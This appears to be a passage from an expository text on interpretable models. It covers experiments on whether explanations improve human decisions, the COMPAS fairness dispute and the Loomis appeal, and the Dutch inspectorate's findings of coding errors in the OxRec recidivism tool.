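Jabbar Zare and colleagues then changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than 5 percentage points in the training data. On the COMPAS data, this limit also greatly reduced the disparities among new defendants. The models stayed about as accurate and needed at most slightly more rules, so a developer who uses one of these methods has little excuse for leaving a large disparity in place.

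Equal coverage does not make the remaining black-box decisions easier to contest. Short rules tend to suit clear cases, such as a 50-year-old with no record, so the defendants sent to the random forest may include many borderline cases, where an explanation would be most useful. The change also had little effect on arbitrariness, since two equally accurate models could still differ on whether a particular defendant is judged by a rule he can read or by the random forest.

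## Whether people decide better when they can see the model

A readable model is worth extra work or lost accuracy only if being able to read it helps someone. Supporters of readable models expect judges and doctors who can follow a model to rely on it when it is right and notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same predictions and showing only one group how the model works.

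### Learning from a machine's rules

In 1988, the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) summarise in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions become more accurate with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those rules to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data.

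A neural network that predicts rearrest could meet the weak criterion, and the program that found the three-rule list for Broward County meets the strong one. To find out whether the program also meets the ultra-strong criterion, a researcher would have to teach the list to one group of people, give another group only the past cases, and compare how well the two groups predict new cases.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in 2018. They defined the comprehensibility of a set of rules as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, without looking at it again. They also measured how long people studied the rules and whether they could give a learned concept a meaningful name. In their experiment on simple classification tasks, people who saw the rules a program had learned from examples became better at classifying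 new cases. Muggleton and colleagues regard this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

Explanations can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as a difference:

effect = accuracy after studying examples with the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

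One experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players claim territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, all participants were told which moves were correct, but only one group received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.

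The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is free:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make exactly one pair, which your opponent must block, so that after the block you can win in two.

Ai and colleagues compared two groups of 29 online participants, one with explanations and one without. All the participants had middling scores on the first 15 positions. The explanations made no difference for positions that a player could win in one move. For wins in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without. For wins in three moves, the group with explanations did worse after training than before.

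Ai and colleagues suggest that a helpful rule has to satisfy two conditions. First, it must be small enough to learn. They picture a learner as searching through all the rules that could fit the examples, and they estimate the number of possible rules with *n* clauses as

number of rules = (m × p^(j+1))^n

Here *m* is the number of patterns a clause can follow, *p* is the number of basic concepts, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In this game *m* is 4 and both *p* and *j* are 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group had trouble covering more than about two clauses' worth of this rule, and a group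 of university students had trouble covering more than about four.

Second, applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move fails this condition, because players who follow it only do what they would have done anyway. According to Ai and colleagues, a rule that takes too much work to apply doesn't help, but it does no harm either, unlike a rule that is too big to learn.

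The evidence for these limits is thin. Ai and colleagues used the same experiment to estimate the limits and to confirm them. Only 13 students took part, and their results showed no clear effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect either. Ai and colleagues attribute this to adults already knowing the game and to the explanations overwhelming the schoolchildren. The participants also had to remember the rules, while a judge could keep a printed scoring card on the desk.

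People may be able to learn a long rule in stages. In a follow-up study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight. Participants sorted better if they first learned to merge two groups that were already in order.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Judges and loan officers who use a model usually receive its prediction along with the facts of a case, then decide for themselves. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this situation, in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York City apartment prices with a model's help.

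Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The prediction came from a linear formula, and only the formula's presentation varied. Some participants saw a formula with two inputs and others saw one with eight. In each group, only some participants could see the coefficients. The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The two formulas were about equally accurate and, after rounding, gave the same price for nearly every apartment.

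In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. Suppose someone guesses that the model will say $1.1 million, it says $1.2 million, the person then estimates $1.0 million, and the apartment turns out to have sold for $1.15 million (invented figures). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues would record three numbers:

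| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation error | Model's prediction against the guess about it | $100,000 |
| Deviation | Model's prediction against the person's estimate | $200,000 |
| Prediction error | Sale price against the person's estimate | $150,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. This is good evidence that a short, visible formula is easier to simulate. Being able to simulate the model matters to a defendant who wants to know how a score would change if the court removed a wrongly recorded conviction.

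Seeing the model didn't lead to better decisions on ordinary apartments. People who saw the two-input formula followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although they said they were slightly more confident in it. Participants with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than a group with no model, but the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it more closely. The eight-input formula with visible coefficients produced the worst results on all three measures, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the data.

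The last two apartments were chosen so that the formula would misprice them. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they were likely to be worth, because it ignored how many bedrooms the apartment had. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the coefficients might have helped them spot the problem. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model gave better estimates than people who had one.

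The later experiments changed parts of the procedure to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the model's large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | People corrected them less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country | People corrected them less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment themselves before they met the model | No significant difference |
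| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning on apartments with an odd layout | People corrected them less without the warning, with no significant difference if they saw it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million, and settles on $1.0 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight was about the same for the visible two-input formula and the eight-input black box. Whether the predictions came from a "model" or a "human expert" also made no significant difference.

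People who priced the apartments first corrected the model's large errors about equally well whether or not they could see its coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons. Participants in the first two experiments had just guessed the model's prediction, and when the model overpriced an apartment, an accurate guess was also too high and may have pulled their own estimates up. The coefficients may also have distracted people from the apartment, and pricing it on their own first would have made them look at it properly.

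The fourth experiment helps separate these reasons. Participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, but seeing its coefficients still made them worse at correcting the prices of the overpriced apartments, so a misleading guess can't be the whole explanation. The disadvantage nearly disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that people overlooked the oddity when they had more to read.

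A court could easily copy both remedies by asking judges to form a view before they see a risk score and by flagging unusual defendants. But flags help only if the software can detect what is unusual, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had chosen the odd apartments themselves. The model could misjudge the risk at home of the pneumonia patients with asthma even if they did not look unusual, so a warning about rare combinations might not have protected them.

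These results are evidence against displaying a model's coefficients beside every case and expecting users to catch its errors, but much weaker evidence against building readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their traps because they had read the formula and seen that it overpriced bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues similarly found the asthma pattern by studying a whole model before any doctor used it on a patient. An expert with a week to look for faults can make better use of a visible formula than a busy user who has to decide the next case.

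Lay users may also misread the coefficients. Kovalerchuk and colleagues object to treating inputs with larger coefficients as more important when the inputs have different units. If a length in decimetres has a coefficient of 2, the same length in metres has a coefficient of 20, and the predictions do not change. Coefficients of $350,000 for bathrooms and $1,000 for square feet mean that one bathroom adds as much to the price as 350 square feet, not that bathrooms matter 350 times as much.

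Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that other details of their formulas may have influenced participants. Those with the two-input formula could see six facts it ignored, and may have thought it too crude. The eight-input formula lowered the price for each additional room, to allow for overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and this may have looked like a mistake.

### Rules and explanations that sound right

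People may not accept a rule even if they can easily apply it. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call a rule comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, and plausible if they are likely to accept it. Designers of rule lists usually assume that shorter rules are better. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether shorter rules are more plausible.

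Their programs produced pairs of rules, one short and one long, that were about equally accurate and covered similar numbers of cases. For example, a program can learn that a mushroom is poisonous if it has a foul smell, or that it is poisonous if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. Each rule covers more than 2,100 poisonous mushrooms in the data and no edible ones. Online participants said which rule in a pair they found more plausible, and how strongly.

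| Subject of the rules | Judgments | Correlation between extra length and preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths by country | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) |

People preferred longer rules on two subjects and had no clear preference on the other two. They may have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". A host who invites "friends and colleagues" means people who are either, and someone who reads a rule this way will think that extra conditions make it cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment, using test questions to exclude people who misunderstood the word. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but only weakened, to 0.28, for mushrooms, so misreading doesn't fully explain it.

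In another experiment, participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. One rule predicted that English-language films would have bad ratings, and was right for about 52% of 995 films. A second covered only English-language films released in 2010, and was right for about 53% of 55. The second figure has a standard error of nearly seven percentage points, against less than two for the first, so the one-point difference is no evidence that the second rule is more accurate. Participants generally preferred rules with a higher percentage and ignored the number of films behind it. A developer who prints an accuracy figure beside each rule should therefore not expect lay readers to discount figures based on few cases.

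Fürnkranz and colleagues review earlier studies, some of which favor short models and others longer ones. Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people answered questions about larger models more slowly and less accurately. Kononenko reported in 1993 that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short, and preferred explanations that gave a weight to every fact about the patient. These findings are compatible, since a short model can be easier to use and a long one easier to believe. They suggest that a hospital that adopts a five-item scoring system may have to persuade its doctors that the missing items would have added little. The system's performance on past patients would be better evidence of this than its brevity.

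A plausible explanation may also lead people to accept a wrong prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence in a model. Language models add to this risk because they can write fluent reasons for any prediction.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such reasons help. In their study, 320 people read descriptions of students, or of adults from census records, and decided whether each student had passed a course or each adult earned more than a certain amount. Everybody saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time on the set of cases the researchers drew from. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation,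 which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. They did affect how often people followed the prediction, but only people given neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than those given none. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down and were no more effective, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

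People can follow a model more often without becoming more accurate if the explanations also make them accept more of its mistakes. With two possible answers,

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where *a* is the share of the model's predictions that are right, *r* is how often people follow the right ones, and *w* is how often they follow the wrong ones. Here is an invented example with *a* at 70%:

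| | Follow right predictions | Follow wrong predictions | Follow the model overall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 85% | 60% | 77.5% | 71.5% |
| With an explanation | 88% | 67% | 81.7% | 71.5% |

Marusich and colleagues found that the rise in reliance came largely from cases in which the model was wrong, but this analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation. They also found that 30% of the people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the model, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% of those who saw the two persuasive styles, though chance could explain this difference.

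GPT-4o was out of date by the time Marusich and colleagues had collected their results, but they don't expect that repeating the experiment would change much, because newer models gave similar predictions and explanations. Their results agree with a 2022 review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people shown explanations based on rules or important inputs are often no more accurate than people shown only the predictions. But Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival.

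Explanations can improve understanding without changing decisions, as the two-input formula did for apartment prices. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which people read stories that a language model had written from SHAP values. These readers understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values, but they agreed with the model about as often. In an earlier study of their own, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when told how uncertain each prediction was than when shown the prediction alone, possibly because the uncertainty gave them a reason to trust some predictions less than others.

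### From online volunteers to judges and doctors

Nearly all these participants were members of the public with little to gain from deciding well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid people a flat fee of between $1.00 and $2.50, however accurate their estimates were. A judge has years of training, more information about each case, and a person's liberty at stake, and so might study a formula more carefully. But a judge with a long list of hearings might only glance at it. The apartment experiments don't show which is more likely.

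The experiments were also short. Participants priced at most twelve apartments in the main part of each experiment, and those in the language-model study made 20 decisions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Users may come to trust an algorithm too much, start to ignore its alerts, or learn when it is reliable.

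Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring these changes separately. Suppose that a hospital has had sepsis alerts for a year, and that the number of cases a doctor would now catch depends on her experience with them (invented figures):

| Doctor's experience with the alerts | Cases caught out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Has never had them | 70 |
| Receives them today for the first time | 80 |
| Has had them all year | 72 |
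| Had them all year, but the hospital has just switched them off | 65 |

The immediate effect of the alerts is 80 − 70 = +10 cases, which is all a one-day experiment would have measured. The habituation effect, which comes from the doctor getting used to the alerts, is 72 − 80 = −8. Their sum, +2, is the total effect in the long run. The last row gives what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, 65 − 70 = −5, which is negative because the doctor has become worse at spotting sepsis without help.

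Visible formulas could have similar delayed effects, good or bad. A judge who finds a scoring card distracting in the first week may know it by heart after a month, and then notice immediately when it omits something important. Or she may stop reading the individual items and look only at the total.

One field experiment randomly varied whether a real judge received an algorithm's help in deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it in 2025 to develop a way of comparing three decision-makers: the judge alone, the judge with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. A court can observe only the outcome of the decision it makes, so their method scores each decision against what the defendant would have done under one baseline decision, such as release.

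This trial measures the value of an algorithm's advice, so it cannot show whether a judge would do better if they could see how the algorithm works. An experiment on that question could not show a judge the formula for some defendants and hide it for others, because the judge would remember it. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price each apartment just before they saw the model's prediction for it. People who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments gave first estimates that were closer to the model's than other people's were, probably because they had learned the coefficients. A court would have to show the formula to some judges and never to others, and it would need many judges to separate the effect of the formula from the ordinary differences between them.

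## Secrecy, error and bias in criminal risk scores

A judge who understands a risk formula can still go wrong if a clerk enters another person's convictions, or if the software applies a different formula from the one on paper. The formula for COMPAS, which American courts use, is secret, but anyone can download the formula for OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used until February 2026. Critics have accused both tools of error and bias. Comparing them helps to separate harm caused by secrecy from harm caused by complexity or a lack of checking.

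### A secret formula that experts designed

Northpointe created COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in 1998. The company became part of equivant in 2017 after merging with other firms. The software uses a questionnaire and a person's criminal record to score three risks: missing court or committing a new felony before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Northpointe originally intended it for planning rehabilitation, but judges began to consult it at sentencing. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it statewide in 2012.

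Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without using a standard machine-learning procedure. The violence score has five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, and subscales for past violence, past noncompliance, and problems with work and education. The designers weighted each input by how strongly it was related to reoffending in their data. Based on the documentation for COMPAS, Rudin thinks it would be an interpretable model if the company published it.

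### The dispute over race

In 2016 ProPublica's reporters obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County and checked which of them police had rearrested within two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among people who were not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
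| Rated lower risk, among people who were rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to be rated lower risk. The reporters concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

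Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. The company considered a tool fair if its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. A judge who sees a rating wants to know what it means, and the last row shows that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of rearrest for each group.

Both descriptions of the data were correct. Later in 2016, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that no tool could have satisfied both sides. If two groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score that means the same for each group must produce unequal error rates.

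A hypothetical tool rates people in two groups of 1,000 as either high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of people rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk are later rearrested, so the ratings are equally calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 500 | 250 |
| Rated high and rearrested | 300 | 150 |
| Rated low and rearrested | 100 | 150 |
| Share of the group rearrested | 40% | 30% |
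| False alarms, among people not rearrested | 200 of 600, or 33% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| Missed, among people rearrested | 100 of 400, or 25% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

A high rating carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but among people who would not be rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely to receive one. The agency could raise group B's false-alarm rate to 33% by moving about 167 of its low-rated people into the high category. But then only 44% of group B's high-rated people would be rearrested, compared with 60% in group A, and a judge would have to interpret "high" differently depending on the defendant's group.

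Chouldechova's version of the proof ties the quantities together in one equation. Let p be the share of a group that the police rearrest, v the share of higher-risk people whom they rearrest, and m the share of rearrested people whom the tool missed. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − m) of the group. For every v people it flags correctly it flags 1 − v wrongly, and the false-alarm rate divides these wrong flags by the 1 − p who were not rearrested:

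false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

This gives 0.51/0.49 × 0.37/0.63 × 0.72, or about 44%, for Black defendants in Broward County and about 23% for white defendants. These match ProPublica's figures, apart from rounding. If v had been 61% and m 38% for both groups, the false-alarm rates would still have been 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difference in rearrest rates.

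Publishing COMPAS would not have removed this conflict. Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition, even though a defendant could work that model out in his head. The proof also doesn't show which kind of equality a court should want, and it takes the rearrest rates as given, although they partly reflect where the police patrol.

Error rates also do not measure how judges used the scores. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues reported in 2024 that the use of COMPAS in Broward County had reduced confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups.

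### Reconstructing the formula

ProPublica's second claim was that Black defendants scored higher even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. This claim relied on the assumption that age has a linear effect, which Rudin disputes.

A wrong assumption about age can make a score appear to depend on race when it doesn't. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 3 at age 40 (invented figures). Half of the Black defendants are 20 and half are 40, while all the white defendants are 30. An analyst who assumes that the score falls by the same amount with each year of age can fit these scores perfectly, by subtracting 0.3 points per year and adding 2 points for being Black. The 2 points appear because a straight line through the Black defendants' scores gives 6 at age 30, while the white defendants' actual score is 4.

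Rudin and colleagues instead estimated a curve for age from the Broward County data and subtracted it from the scores. They found that they did not need race to explain the remainder once they accounted for criminal history. The curve also conflicts with Northpointe's documentation, so neither the company nor its critics had described the formula in a way that matched the data.

The result does not prove that COMPAS ignores race. The curve is a hypothesis, and the public data leave out most of the questionnaire, including questions about money and work that may be related to race. Rudin and colleagues also found that the scores depended less on criminal history than expected, so the scores could depend on something a court would not want to consider.

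Many people in the data had long criminal records but low risk scores. Some of these scores may be typing mistakes and others may be what the formula actually gives, but only the company can tell which. The secrecy did direct harm, because researchers spent years arguing about a calculation that the company could have published on one page.

### Eric Loomis's appeal

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores at sentencing and gave him six years in prison.

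Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the accuracy of a secret score, that the score described people like him rather than him individually, and that it took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that he could check the information the score used, which was his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that counting sex made the predictions more accurate. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

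The Wisconsin court also required every report that contains a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside it knows how the tool weighs the factors;
- the score comes from data on groups and cannot single out a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have questioned whether such tools rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
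- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin;
- the corrections department's purposes for COMPAS were treatment, supervision and parole, and its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge who has read these warnings knows to be careful, but can't tell whether a particular score is too high or too low. The fourth warning concerns checking the scores, which the state could have done against its own records without knowing the formula. The trade secret mattered most for Loomis's first argument, because a defendant who confirms that all his answers are right still can't check how the score was calculated from them.

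The lawyer Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that New York's parole board had turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent prison record, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found that an official had answered one of the questions wrongly, but because the weights were secret, he could not show the board how much the mistake had raised his score.

### How many entries can go wrong

Rudin assumes that clerks mistype 1% of entries and that all 130 entries on the form count toward the risk score, which gives a 73% chance of at least one typing error. If only the six factors that equivant mentions determine the score, and each is a single entry, the chance is about 6%.

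The true figure for the risk score probably lies between these. Three of the five ingredients in the violence score are subscales that each combine several answers. If the five ingredients together needed 30 entries, the chance would be 26%. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside the company can determine the exact number, so even the size of this risk is hard to estimate.

The 1% is also only an illustration. Real mistakes tend to cluster, because one error in a criminal record can make several answers wrong. Many mistakes are too small to change a decision.

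People can still make typing errors when a formula is public. Rudin and colleagues mention an error in a public scoring system that contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail. A lawyer on either side can recalculate a public score in a few minutes, but someone has to do it, and it seems that nobody did in the Netherlands.

### A published formula and the wrong code

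The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) estimates the chance that a person will reoffend within one or two years. Researchers at Oxford University fitted it in 2016 to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Its Dutch version uses 13 facts, including age, sex, time in detention, drug misuse, income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The tool adds up the weights given to these facts and uses a formula to convert the total into a percentage. For reoffending of any kind, less than 30% counts as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium, and more than 50% as high. The developers published all of this in scientific journals.

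The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec in 2018. In 2023 and 2024 they used it just over 43,500 times a year, in every report that advises a prosecutor or judge. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) that the organisations' software had never calculated the risk correctly.

The inspectors identified three faults in the code. The most serious was that the programmers had swapped two formulas, so the software used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in detention, and vice versa. This made the predicted risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else. The software also counted prisoners who had served less than six months as people who had not been in detention. For them the two mistakes cancelled out, because the swap meant the software used the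 prisoners' formula after all.

The third fault was a wrong number. In the published model for general reoffending, drug misuse has a weight of 0.571, but the software used 0.512. OxRec is a Cox model, a type of regression for how soon something happens, in which a weight w changes the risk like this:

risk with the factor = 1 − (1 − risk without it)^(e^w)

Suppose a person's risk would be 33% without the drug problem (an invented figure). The correct weight raises it to about 51%, which is high risk, while the mistyped weight raises it to about 49%, which is medium. This example leaves out a later adjustment for Dutch data, but it shows how one mistyped weight can change the risk category a judge sees.

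Some faults were in the design rather than the code. The Dutch version left out two of the original model's inputs: migration background, to avoid discrimination, and severe mental illness, because the Dutch records did not contain it. Dropping an input properly requires refitting the model, because the weights depend on each other. Instead, the software gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, the share of Swedish prisoners who had one, and treated everyone as free of severe mental illness. It therefore underestimated the risk for people with psychosis, and probation officers could not enter the diagnosis.

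### Whether publication helped

The published formula helped the inspectors. They compared the source code, the design documents and the record of past versions with the scientific papers. They could not have known from the code alone that 0.512 was wrong, but the papers give the correct value, 0.571. They could also use the papers to calculate what the correct predictions would have been. An inspector of COMPAS would need Northpointe's internal specifications to make the same comparison.

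But the formula had been public for all of the seven years in which nobody noticed the faults. Outsiders could see the correct formula, but the faults were in software that only the probation service could see. A lawyer who had the 13 answers could in principle have put them into the published formula and found that the results did not match the percentages in the defendant's report. This would have taken some statistical skill and a reason to doubt the printed figures.

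The probation service was much better placed to find the faults. It could have discovered the swap with one simple test, by calculating an invented prisoner's risk by hand and comparing the result with the software's. The inspectors found that too few tests of this kind had been done. Before adopting the model, the service had asked the developers to validate it on the records of 15,401 Dutch people, but that study tested the formula, not the software the service later used. The service had no arrangement for repeating the study. If it had compared the software's predictions with later convictions, it would probably have noticed that prisoners were being reconvicted more often than predicted.

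No single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and the people who understood them were scattered across the three organisations. Probation officers could not easily notice a problem either. They often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend, and the software did not show them the weights, so they could not see which facts had raised a score. A training podcast told them that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. They saw OxRec's result immediately before giving their final judgment, and the two agreed in 78% of cases. Some of that agreement must come from both being right about the same people, and *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* does not separate this from officers deferring to OxRec.

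The service also uses three older tools for men accused or convicted of sex offences. Each adds up whole-number points, and officers can see the points for every answer. The inspectors found no faults in the code for these tools, although the software does not combine their results as the manuals require. Simple addition may be easier to program correctly, though this single comparison is weak evidence for that. Two of the tools have never been validated on Dutch offenders, so their predictions may be poor even if the code is correct.

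Publication did help an outsider object to the choice of inputs. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that a neighbourhood score can stand in for ethnicity. The probation service and a developer replied that the score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors saw this as an argument against using it, because an input that adds so little is hard to justify if it may discriminate. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treats both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and permits them only under strict conditions. The service had not tested whether OxRec would predict worse without them, and both were still in the model five years after van Dijck's article.

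### How many people it affected

To measure the damage, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service had calculated it.

| | Correct category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

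The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), says that the faults led to a wrong assessment in about a quarter of the recommendations. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the 21% is a share of possible answer sheets, in which a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Nobody has counted the real cases. The true share is lower if most of the people the service assesses have answers on which the faults matter little, but it could equally be higher.

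In NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026), Seena Fazel, one of the developers, disputed the findings. He said that the errors arose when the local software was built and that the original developers had no part in building it. This is a fair defence for the swapped formulas and the wrong weight, because the published model was correct. He also denied that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying that his group had revised it for the Netherlands. But according to the inspectors, that revision lowered everyone's predicted risk in the same way and left the Swedish weights unchanged. The model ranked a reoffender as higher risk than a non-reoffender 68% of the time on Dutch data, down from 75% in Sweden.

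Fazel's group ran its own simulation of 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. This may be consistent with the Inspectorate's results. In the Inspectorate's simulation of general reoffending, about three-quarters of the predictions were too low, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rest were too high, by 6.2. The average error is only about 2 points if overestimates and underestimates offset each other, but the typical prediction is off by about 5. Fazel did not say whether he let them offset each other. He added that no more than 3% of people in comparable groups have a severe mental illness, whereas half the people in a list of every combination presumably have one. That objection is a good reason to doubt the 21%, but even with a small average error, an individual prisoner's predicted risk can be wrong by 15 points.

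The effect on sentences is unknown. The inspectors found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec, but did not study how much it had influenced them. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the state secretary for justice regretted the errors. He told parliament that nobody could establish afterwards whether they had changed any advice, because an officer's judgment cannot be reconstructed. He attributed the 21% to the software, although the Inspectorate's simulation also included the effect of leaving out the two facts.

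His successor, Van Bruggen, answered "no" when a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people punished too heavily because of an algorithm (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). That answer is not very reassuring if nobody can identify such a case. The service could at least recalculate old scores where it kept the 13 answers, and tell people whose category was wrong.

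### Repair and suspension

The inspectors warned the ministry and the probation service in mid-2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the Inspectorate's findings became public. Van Bruggen explained the delay in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), saying that the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements for its many officers. Officers now assess risk without OxRec and have a colleague review the result.

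The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking all of the software, and the ministry promised parliament an update in the autumn of 2026. The service must also take European law into account, since the Inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk AI system. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines which systems the law puts in that category.

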